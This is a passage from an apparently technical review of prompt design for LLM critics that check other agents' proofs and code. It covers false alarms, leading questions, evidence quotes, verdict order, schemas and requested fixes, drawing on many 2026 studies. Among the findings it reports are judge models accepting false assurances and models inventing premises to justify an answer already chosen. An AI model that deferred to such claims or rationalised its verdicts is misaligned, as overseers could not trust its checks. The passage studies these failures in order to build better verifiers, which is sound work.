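| Hard2Verify (olympiad-level proofs) | 163 / 37 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 / 35 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

OSVerify makes many more model calls than a single judge, but extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. When every method could use about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4 per cent of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2 per cent and the trained version 94.8 per cent. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve voting. If a model overlooks an error whenever it reads the whole proof, more votes from that model won't catch it.

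In the main comparison, the team chose the rejection thresholds using the test solutions, which favours every method with an adjustable threshold. In a separate check, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions in either group.

Nie and colleagues deliberately used models too weak to solve many of the problems reliably. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI that the team examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other models had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

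### Does naming a risk lead the critic to find it?

One objection to naming a concern is that the critic may report an error because the prompt suggested one. Language models often agree with what they read, and a question about a particular mistake implies that somebody suspects it. If so, naming a concern would increase false alarms along with correct catches.

A leading question can distort a check. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), researchers showed a vision model a frame from a video and a claim about the video, and asked, "Does the image support this claim?" The model approved all 40 claims, including some the researchers had deliberately made false. It agreed that a car was blue when the frame came from a cartoon with no car in it. Its reasons only restated the claims. The question led the model to miss errors because the easy answer was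 that the claim had support.

Wording can also push a critic towards false alarms. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different instructions. In one version they asked the models to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in another they asked them to identify potential violations. The C and C++ test set contained 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. Asking for violations raised the detection rate for vulnerable functions by an average of 19.6 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 18.3 points. The proportion of warnings that were correct hardly changed.

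An earlier verdict had a similar effect. Shahriar and colleagues told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". On average, the "VULNERABLE" label raised the share of vulnerable functions the models caught by 14.6 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 14.0 points. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3, however, flagged less code after reading "VULNERABLE". When models changed their verdict to vulnerable, they often failed to identify the actual weakness, so they had become more willing to object without getting better at finding faults.

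These prompts created a general suspicion but didn't name an error that the model could look for in the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested more specific claims. They took pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the vulnerability repaired, and added notes that resembled the output of a code analysis program. Some notes were false alarms, which said that a repaired function lacked a safety check. Others were false assurances, which said that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each with that of true notes about the same operations.

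False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 per cent. False assurances, however, reduced the share of vulnerable functions caught by up to 19 percentage points. In one example, the model was told that line 12 checked whether an index was negative, when it only returned an error code.

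The models' answers suggest why the two kinds of note differed. When a note said a check was missing, the models usually went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the alarm. When a note said the check was there, they more often repeated the statement and moved on. The model deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80 per cent of its answers when given a false alarm, but in only 28 per cent when given a false assurance. However, qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms, and kimi-k2.6, which flagged nearly every function, responded little to either.

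This is a fairly strong answer to the objection for a critic with a named concern. A specific allegation gives the critic something to check, and a capable model can often tell when it's false. Shahriar and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because "identify violations" raises suspicion without specifying what to check. But Liu and Gao's models judged whole functions with the notes as background, whereas MASRubric requires a verdict on one stated risk.

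In a separate test, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check individual claims. It refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check one. It also rejected 45 per cent of the true concerns. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because a concern counted as true if the function itself did not guarantee safety, even if the code calling it did. Even so, the result suggests the opposite danger to the one in the objection, which is that a critic given an allegation may reject it too readily and miss a real error.

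Mathematical proofs are harder to check than the presence of a line of code, and a validator can accept false allegations about them. In the OSVerify test with separately chosen thresholds, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms required all 16 answers to be SUBSTANTIAL. Two official Putnam solutions still met this threshold because the validator had unanimously accepted at least one false allegation against each. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, but training helped. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false alarms on Putnam100, the untrained system could reject no invalid solutions, while the trained one rejected 85.8 per cent.

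Prompt design may also reduce the problem. The OSVerify validator must treat each allegation as a hypothesis and restate the exact claim that the allegation disputes. If the allegation relies on a counterexample, the validator must confirm that it satisfies all the proof's assumptions. The NOT-REAL label also gives the validator a clear way to dismiss the allegation. But Nie and colleagues did not test these instructions separately, and Liu and Gao's results are a reason for caution. In their first experiment, telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points when the assurances were false. On new functions, the gain was only 8 points and could have been due to chance.

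Checking the notes in a separate model call was more dependable. The first call compared each note with the code, and the auditor then saw which notes the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant. OSVerify uses a similar separation, and MASRubric checks each criterion in a separate call.

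Some of MASRubric's wording encourages the critic to find errors, and some discourages it. The applicability condition is neutral by design, but the template labels the inspection directive a "Specific Risk" and asks whether the agent has committed a fatal error. The presumption of validity, however, favours passing the message. The critic did not object to everything, as 94 per cent of messages on GSM8K and 53 per cent on the harder half of OlymMATH passed the first audit. Some false alarms are still possible, because a message could pass even if one of its three verdicts reported a flaw. Wang and colleagues did not compare wordings of the same risk.

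Naming a concern in the prompt may matter most for errors that are hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) altered written explanations of moral judgements about images by removing necessary steps, adding contradictions or inventing details. Human readers who were asked only whether an explanation contained an error noticed 39 per cent of the omissions but 69 per cent of the contradictions. Models given the same task caught contradictions and invented details with high accuracy, but were far less reliable on omissions. Missing steps are a good candidate for a named concern because nothing in the text draws attention to them.

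### Errors outside the named concern

A critic can follow its instructions perfectly and still pass faulty work if the error lies outside the area of concern. The function that was supposed to find the largest sum of *k* consecutive numbers stopped one position early, but if the area of concern were "when the code handles negative numbers", the correct verdict would be that the function has no error of that kind. Under the MASRubric template, the critic must explain how the quoted passage violates the area of concern, so the faulty loop wouldn't belong in the reply. The critic would have no reason to look for the fault, though it might mention it anyway.

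A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the share of fatal errors that fall under at least one of the selected concerns, and *h* the chance that the critic recognises an error when it does. Ignoring lucky finds, the critic catches a share

$$c \times h$$

of all fatal errors. Suppose a general critic catches 50 per cent, while a critic with the right named concern catches 80 per cent. The named concerns are better only if they cover more than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of the errors. A sharper check is no advantage if the system usually selects the wrong thing to check.

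Coverage depends on where the concerns come from. MASRubric's bank contains only mistakes that the miner identified in failed runs on particular training sets. It therefore excludes faulty reasoning that happened to produce a right answer, and it may lack the errors that arise in new kinds of problem. Retrieval can also miss a relevant criterion in the bank. With Qwen3-14B, the critic selected no criterion for 8.7 per cent of messages.

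OSVerify can respond to errors that nobody has seen before, but its validator never examines an error that the proposer overlooks. On Hard2Verify, the untrained system rejected 84.7 per cent of invalid solutions, and training the validator brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues explain that the system was already limited by what the proposer found. To widen the search, the proposer's prompt suggests types of error to look for but tells the proposer not to restrict itself to them. When the proposer reads the complete solution, it also checks whether the work fulfils the whole task. For example, a proof that a quantity is at most 10 may contain no false statement and still fail to show that 10 is the maximum.

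A relevant concern can also be too literal. In the second audit of the nonagon problem, the critic passed the solver's work on the criterion `ANGLE_DEPENDENCY_CHECK` because the solver had recognised that the perimeter depended on the angle at each corner, even though the solver had chosen the wrong angle. The criteria overlapped enough that three of the other four still led the critic to the error.

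A list of concerns may even make the critic less careful about everything else. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to judge 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without help, in 11 when given facts about the code, and in only five or six when given the same facts as a checklist. After working through the checklist, the model declared more functions safe. The sample is small, but the model appeared to treat the audit as finished once it had completed the list.

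One remedy would be to use MASRubric's generic criterion alongside the specific ones it retrieves. The generic criterion could catch unexpected errors while the retrieved criteria covered familiar ones, but this would require one more model call per message. Wang and colleagues tested the generic criterion only as a replacement for the retrieved criteria, so it isn't known whether the two would work better together.

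## Evidence quotes, explanations and the order of the fields

In the MASRubric templates, a critic that finds the named risk in a peer agent's work must show where it is with an evidence quote.

*ReviewGrounder* (2026), a study of model-written reviews of scientific papers, gives examples of criticism without a location. One is the complaint that a paper "lacks a clear and detailed explanation", with no reference to a section, table or figure. The paper's authors can hardly rebut such a complaint or act on it. A quote gives the peer agent a specific passage to defend or change. It also spares a second reader, whether a person or another model, from searching the whole work, and a simple program can check whether the passage exists.

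### Checking a quote by string matching

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, checked quotes in answers to medical questions, where models had to back each claim with a passage copied from a clinical guideline. Adapted to a critic, the check has four steps:

1. Search the peer agent's output for the exact quote. If the quote occurs once, record its position. If it occurs several times, as a line like `i += 1` might, ask the critic for a longer quote.
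2. If the search fails, remove differences of formatting from both texts and search again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put everything in lower case, replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduced each run of spaces to one, and dropped list bullets and table markup.
3. If the quote contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the pieces, which must occur in their original order. The medical study ignored pieces shorter than ten characters and required at least two longer ones.
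4. If nothing matches, ask the critic once more for an exact copy. If that fails too, mark the quote as unverified.

The second step needs changes for code and mathematics. Converting text to lower case turns `N` and `n` into the same variable, and a rule that drops bullets may also drop a minus sign at the start of a line. The rule for spaces treats `len(a)-k` and `len(a) - k` as different, although they mean the same in Python, but ignores indentation, which can be the error in a Python program.

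An allegation can be true even if its quote can't be verified. In the first audit of the nonagon problem, the critic mostly paraphrased the solver, and the solver's answer was wrong. A system that drops every allegation with an unverified quote will raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. A less drastic system would replace a paraphrase with the passage it paraphrases and drop the allegation only if no such passage exists. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, used a model to sort unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications, with 89 per cent accuracy.

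MASRubric's published procedure has no such check. It goes straight from the critic's verdicts to the share of criteria that the message satisfies.

### How often models misquote

These two studies also measured how accurately models quote. In both, models had to support their own claims with quotes. A critic instead quotes another agent's mistake, so the figures are only a rough guide to how accurately critics quote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 questions, and the table shows five of those models. The last two columns cover only claims with at least one quote that passed the check.

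| Model | Exact quotes (%) | Quotes that passed all the matching rules (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotes (%) | Claims with no support from their quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 36.2 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 44.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 37.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 0.2 |

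Most models can now copy quotes reliably. For 11 of the 14, more than 94 per cent of quotes passed the check, and the other three were all small models. The matching rules matter most for these three. An exact search would have rejected more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes, but 24 per cent of its quotes differed from the source only in formatting. Even with the looser rules, a critic that misquoted as often as this model would lose nearly a third of its allegations.

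*VetScore* reports a similar gap between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied 93 per cent of its excerpts exactly, while Mistral Small 4 copied only 42 per cent. Mistral's failures were also more serious, since it paraphrased about 23 per cent of its excerpts and fabricated more than 14 per cent. GPT-5.4 had 80 per cent exact matches, but 93 per cent when the check allowed for the ellipses it often used.

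Choosing the right passage was harder than copying it. Claude Opus 5 almost never quoted something irrelevant, but its quotes usually supported only part of the claim. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote recommended aspirin without giving a starting week. The missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37 to 85 per cent. A language model judged the support in these tests, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

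A critic can make the same mistake. In the constructed example of a function that finds the largest sum of *k* consecutive numbers, the evidence quote was the loop line, `for i in range(len(a) - k):`. That line is wrong only because the next one adds up the numbers from `i` to `i + k`, so a reader who saw only the quote could not confirm the error. A better prompt would ask for every passage that the allegation depends on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which required the quotes to support every point of a claim. With most models, the quotes then supported the claims better, though the size of the improvement varied. The instruction left the accuracy of copying largely unchanged.

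### What a matching quote leaves open

String matching shows that the peer agent wrote the quoted passage, but not that the passage contains an error. For example, a standard proof that √2 is irrational begins, "Suppose √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b." A critic could quote this sentence exactly and report a fatal error because the equation is false. The report would be wrong, because the proof makes this assumption only to derive a contradiction.

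*HalluJudge* (2026), a method for detecting unfounded comments in automated code review, sets a stricter standard by counting a claim as grounded only if the code change fully entails it. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole review comment a hallucination. A string search can't apply this standard, because deciding what the code entails requires judgement. The search is still a useful first filter because it takes little compute and removes invented passages before a person or a second model spends time on them.

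### Errors with no text to quote

A strict quote rule also works against errors of omission. Suppose the task is to delete a user's account and all uploaded files, then send a confirmation. The peer agent writes:

```python
def delete_account(user):
    database.remove(user.id)
    send_confirmation(user.email)
```

Both lines do what they should. The fatal error is that nothing deletes the files, so the code contains no faulty snippet for the critic to copy. A critic that follows the MASRubric code template literally has to write "N/A" in the first field, which the template also requires for valid code. The critic then fills in the remaining fields after an entry that marks the code as sound, which may lead it to pass the code.

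The prompt can instead let the critic quote the requirement that the work fails to meet. Here the critic would quote "all uploaded files" from the task description and note that no line of the function deletes them. A separate field should record whether a quote comes from the task or the output, so that the program searches the right text.

For some omissions, the critic can quote the step that needed the missing part. If a function divides by `len(a)` without checking for an empty list, the critic can quote the division. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses this method in a verifier prompt for International Mathematical Olympiad-level proofs. Its sample report quotes the line where the solution swaps a limit and an integral, and explains that the solution gives no justification for the swap, such as a proof of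 uniform convergence.

Allegations of omission are harder to check than other allegations. A program can confirm that the task mentions uploaded files, but not that the code fails to delete them. A second reader has to examine the whole function, and may still be unsure, because `database.remove` might delete the files itself. A prompt that allows such allegations will probably produce some more false alarms. Forbidding them would discourage the critic from reporting a kind of error that models already find hard to notice, as Park and colleagues found with missing steps in explanations.

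MASRubric's generic mathematics criterion covers missing edge cases, but the template containing it still instructs the critic to quote "the problematic part" verbatim. Wang and colleagues don't explain what the critic should quote when a case is missing.

### Verdict first or verdict last

The MASRubric templates put the verdict last so that it can depend on the earlier fields. Let *x* be the prompt, *e* the quote and explanation, and *v* the verdict. With the verdict last, the probability of a complete reply is

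$$P(e \mid x) \times P(v \mid x, e)$$

and with the verdict first it is

$$P(v \mid x) \times P(e \mid x, v)$$

In the second formula, *v* does not depend on *e*, so any step-by-step checking in the explanation comes too late to change the verdict.

The order of the fields can make a large difference to the judgement. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), an older GPT-4 model rated sets of dialogues in JSON. Its average score was 5.34 when it gave its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment doesn't show which order gives better judgements.

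Even when the verdict comes last, it may not follow from the explanation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward another answer changed the model's answer, and the model sometimes invented premises to justify the new one. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judge models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, they had usually listed evidence on both sides.

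*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to putting the verdict last. Its judges read answers to medical and scientific questions and decided whether each answer met a stated criterion, such as advising an unconscious person to go to hospital. The judges gave an explanation then a verdict, a verdict then an explanation, or a verdict alone. The study covered eight settings, combining two judges (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B), two models that wrote the answers and two subjects. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it was the most accurate format in five settings. In seven, it also produced explanations that matched the verdict more often than explaining first did, although this measure clearly favours explanations written to fit an existing verdict.

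The verdict-first judges were more accurate overall than those that explained first, but while they recognised more of the answers that met a criterion, they recognised fewer of those that failed it. For a critic, that would mean fewer false alarms and more missed errors. Such a shift can raise accuracy if most of the work is sound. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sound and a judge correctly assesses 80 per cent of both the sound and the faulty answers, for an accuracy of 80 per cent. If it becomes more lenient and correctly assesses 90 per cent of the sound answers but only 60 per cent of the faulty ones, its accuracy rises to 84 per cent, but it misses eight errors instead of four.

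The study has other limits as evidence about critics. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. The judges also checked answers against written requirements, which seldom takes a long chain of deductions. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then follow it to a wrong verdict. Their training experiments fit this idea. When the judges' verdicts were used as rewards to train other models, putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint best result in all eight settings with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but in only four of eight with the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

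Yet the verdict-first format also did better than the verdict alone in most of the training settings. The explanation can't have improved those verdicts, because the judge wrote it afterwards. Either the instruction to give a reason improved them, or part of the difference is noise.

Two other studies found little or no benefit from explaining first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders on checking factual claims. Qwen3-8B, the same model that MASRubric uses as its critic, scored 89.5 per cent with the verdict first and 88.0 with the justification first. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the justification first, scoring 72.5 per cent against 69.7. The paper attributes the small differences to the task being simple enough for a model to decide without much deliberation. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge of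 short texts agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation. Putting the score first also cut each judgement from 150 tokens to about 10, because the researchers needed only the score.

The results that favour reasoning first come from harder comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. On the harder of two test sets, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52 per cent, while a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning helped in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference on simple factual questions, and sometimes made judgements worse by bringing in irrelevant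 considerations.

The difficulty of the check probably explains much of this disagreement. A model may see at once whether an answer mentions a hospital, but it usually has to work through a loop to find out whether the loop stops one position early. So putting the verdict last is still better for a model that checks mathematics or code and can't reason before it replies. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because none of these studies reversed the order of the fields in a prompt for finding fatal errors.

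The argument is much weaker for models that reason before they write their visible reply. Huang and Yang's verifier prompt asks for the final verdict first, then a list of findings with quotes, then a step-by-step log. They ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, which all reason before replying, so the verdict could depend on checking the model had already done. With each model, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Huang and Yang did not test another order, so the result shows only that a verdict-first report can work well with such models. This order also gives readers the most important information first.

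### Verdicts that a program can read

In a multi-agent system, a program has to read the critic's verdict and act on it, which is awkward if the critic replies in free text. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six kinds of pattern in turn, from a verdict in a box to any late occurrence of the words "correct" or "incorrect". It must avoid matching the "correct" inside "incorrect". If one kind of pattern occurs several times, the parser uses the last occurrence, and if nothing matches, the verdict is undefined.

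Asking for JSON in the prompt makes a critic's reply easier for software to read but doesn't guarantee that it will be readable. In *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, models returned well-formed JSON in 90.6 per cent of 22,800 attempts. If a critic failed at the same rate, and each failure was independent, about a quarter of messages given three checks would have at least one unreadable verdict.

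Developers can enforce the format instead. A schema lists the required fields, their types and their permitted values, and the software that runs the model blocks any token that would violate the schema. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the effect while studying how often judges change their verdicts between identical runs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers and had to end its free-text reply with A, B or "tie", about 24 per cent of its verdicts were unreadable. With a schema that required an explanation followed by a verdict, about zero were. Across the full study, at least 99.8 per cent of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

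The 24 per cent failure rate is not typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no unreadable verdicts with the same free-text instructions. Gemini's failures came from replies that ran past the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. An explanation for such a comparison normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long replies to repetition loops, which can occur at temperature 0, and to an unusually small allowance for reasoning. A normal allowance would probably have prevented most of the long replies. It is unclear why the schema worked so well, since a model can also get stuck in a loop inside a JSON field, but the enforced format seems to have made loops less likely.

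This failure is a practical drawback of putting the verdict last, because a reply that is cut short loses its last field first. Limiting the length of the earlier fields reduces the risk, and the MASRubric templates specify a concise analysis. The program also needs a rule for verdicts it can't read. Counting them as passes adds missed errors, and counting them as flaws adds false alarms. Running the check again avoids both, unless the reply fails repeatedly.

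A schema that forces the verdict to come first can do more harm than an unreadable reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not naturally begin with a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs. When the researchers forced a choice from the first token on those pairs, the judges mostly picked whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changed the preferred one in 89.7 per cent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 per cent when the judges could finish their replies. Overall accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. A critic that checks a single message has no pair to choose from, but a forced early verdict could hide a similar bias, such as a preference for "false".

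Enforcing a schema also does little for the content of the fields. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders, with the format either requested in the prompt or enforced by a schema. With the schema enforced, the share of orders with the right content went from 83.0 to 81.3 per cent for the strongest model and from 31.3 to 30.7 per cent for Qwen3-30B, but neither change was significant. A critic's schema can guarantee that `evidence_quote` contains text and that `is_flawed` is true or false, but a separate program has to search for the quote in the output being checked. That program can also reject contradictory replies, such as a flaw verdict with "N/A" as the suggested fix.

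## Requiring a proposed fix

Prompt designers use the proposed fix in two ways. In MASRubric, a critic that can't name a specific correction must pass the work, which should make false alarms rarer. In other prompts, the critic gives its verdict first and, if the verdict is NO, then explains the error and corrects it. In an experiment by Jin and Chen, adding this explanation and correction made false alarms much more common.

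### Asking for a fix after the verdict

Jin and Chen tested whether models can tell from a task description and the code alone, without running anything, if a program does what it should. They used three collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with over 700 tasks in all. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so the study could count both false alarms and missed errors. Five models judged every program under three prompts:

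- **Verdict only.** Does the code meet the requirement? Answer YES or NO.
- **Verdict and explanation.** Answer YES or NO, then briefly explain why.
- **Verdict, explanation and fix.** Answer YES or NO. If the answer is NO, explain why, referring to particular lines or behaviour, and then correct the code.

The added requirements affected GPT-4o most. On HumanEval, it rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5 per cent when it also had to explain, and 73.2 per cent when it had to explain and fix. Its rate of missed errors fell from 2.4 per cent to zero once the prompt asked for an explanation.

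GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the shortest prompt and 120 under the longest. It caught only four more bugs with the longest prompt, so the 77 extra false alarms lowered its accuracy over all the HumanEval programs from 86 to 63 per cent. If half of all programs are buggy, as in the experiment, the longest prompt would be the better choice only if a missed bug did more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one in ten were buggy, it would have to do more than 170 times as much harm.

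The other models reacted less, or differently. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected under each of the three prompts, ordered from shortest to longest.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
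| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

Requiring only an explanation with the verdict had no consistent effect: it sharply raised false alarms for GPT-4o and Llama, lowered them for Mistral and changed little for Gemini. Requiring a fix as well raised false alarms on all three collections for every model except Llama, by between 2 and 30 percentage points compared with the prompt that asked only for a verdict and an explanation. Llama's false alarm rate fell, but it had been close to 90 per cent.

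Missed errors often moved in the opposite direction to false alarms. When Mistral had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it rejected fewer correct programs but passed 14.6 per cent of the buggy ones, up from 6.7 per cent. When it also had to propose a fix, it rejected more correct and buggy programs alike. Such changes suggest that the prompt mainly alters how readily a model rejects code. Llama doesn't fit this pattern on QuixBugs, where also requiring a fix raised its missed errors from 5 to 30 per cent while its false alarms stayed high.

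The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. In an earlier study that used only correct programs, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of the HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict and 89.0 per cent when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The rejection rate rose in both studies, but the verdict-only rate was nearly twice as high in this one.

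The earlier study also tried two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One had the model list the obligations in the task description and check the code against each. The other had it describe what the program should do, then what it does, and compare the two. GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval fell to 28.0 per cent with the list and 14.6 per cent with the comparison. But on MBPP, the list raised them from 36.3 to 51.7 per cent. Both prompts also moved the verdict to the end, so dropping the request for a fix may not explain the improvement. And because the study contained no buggy programs, a model that had only become more lenient would also have scored better.

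### How a request can change a verdict

All three prompts in the main experiment put the verdict first. GPT-4o does not reason before it replies, so it chose YES or NO before writing any explanation or fix. The request itself must have changed its choice.

The reason is uncertain. The longest prompt includes instructions for what to do after a NO but none for after a YES, which may suggest that NO is the expected answer. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that asking for explanations and fixes can imply standards the task never mentioned, such as good programming practice. They used only one wording for each prompt, which may explain part of the effect.

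The experiment therefore doesn't directly test MASRubric's rule. The MASRubric templates put the fix before the verdict, instruct the critic to presume that the work is valid, and let it write "N/A" instead of a correction. These features may or may not cancel the suspicion that a request for a fix creates. A direct test would run one critic on the same programs with and without the rule, changing nothing else.

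Even with the longest prompt, which required corrected code with every NO, GPT-4o rejected 120 sound programs. A model can nearly always rewrite a program that already works, so a proposed fix is weak evidence that anything was broken. The rule can stop vague complaints, but a model can still satisfy it with a specific complaint that is wrong.

A fix is better evidence if the system tests it. Jin and Chen later did this with a filter that runs both the original and corrected programs. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) adds a second comparison, in which a real finding should disappear after the repair but remain after an unrelated edit.

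### Reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by the main reason the model gave. Four reasons accounted for 87 per cent of them:

| Reason | Share of false alarms | Typical allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no input on which it would fail |
| Invented requirement | 14.1% | The code violates a condition that the task never stated |
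| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code stops one step early or late, although its limits are right |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the model has misunderstood |

Few of the remaining false alarms were complaints about style, speed or numerical precision. The models nearly always claimed that the program did the wrong thing, so a prompt that only told the critic to ignore style, speed and precision would have prevented few of these false alarms.

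Requiring a specific fix might expose some of the vague logic errors. It is much less likely to stop invented requirements, because they often come with an obvious fix. If a critic wrongly flags a function for accepting negative numbers, it can supply the exact line that rejects them. That fix is concrete and changes what the program does, even though the program was already correct.

Some explanations contradicted the verdict. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own replies, roughly 2 per cent of the total. In 93 per cent of these, the model had answered NO and then described the code as correct. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88 per cent of them it had answered YES and then described defects. Llama and Mistral also contradicted themselves more often by answering YES and then criticising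 the code.

One would expect GPT-4o's contradictions when the verdict comes first, since a model that answers NO and then finds nothing wrong can't take its answer back. Asking for a fix didn't reliably make explanations more coherent. The number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini.

A correct rejection can also come with a wrong diagnosis. When the models rightly rejected buggy code under the longest prompt, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The explanations matched the recorded type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent. Models were best at diagnosing missing logic, getting 81 per cent of those bugs right, but they misdiagnosed 55 per cent of the bugs that involved superfluous logic.

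This gap probably overstates how often the fix would be wrong. The symptom is easy to name because nearly every faulty program produces incorrect output, but the types of bug overlap. In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number looped until the number equalled 12 instead of 0. The model called this missing logic, while the recorded type was a wrong value, but it correctly explained that the loop should continue until the number reached 0.

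*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that a correct verdict is not a good reason to trust the explanation behind it. The study checked six stages of reasoning in models that analyse security vulnerabilities, and at every stage errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. A system that forwards a critic's fix to the peer agent therefore needs some reason to trust the fix besides a correct verdict.

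### Evidence from newer models

The models in Jin and Chen's experiment are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest studies of newer critics don't repeat the comparison of prompts, but they show how current models handle sound and faulty code.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. The models could run code, and the prompt let them reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each of three effort settings. It passed 45 to 67 per cent of the 55 incorrect patches, depending on the setting.

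This is nearly the reverse of GPT-4o's behaviour under the longest prompt, and it shows that a critic with a low false alarm rate can still be a weak safeguard. In 32 of the 55 cases, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked, so some of the apparent missed errors may be correct passes. Shen and colleagues also used the same prompt throughout, so the result does not show that newer models are immune to a request for a fix.

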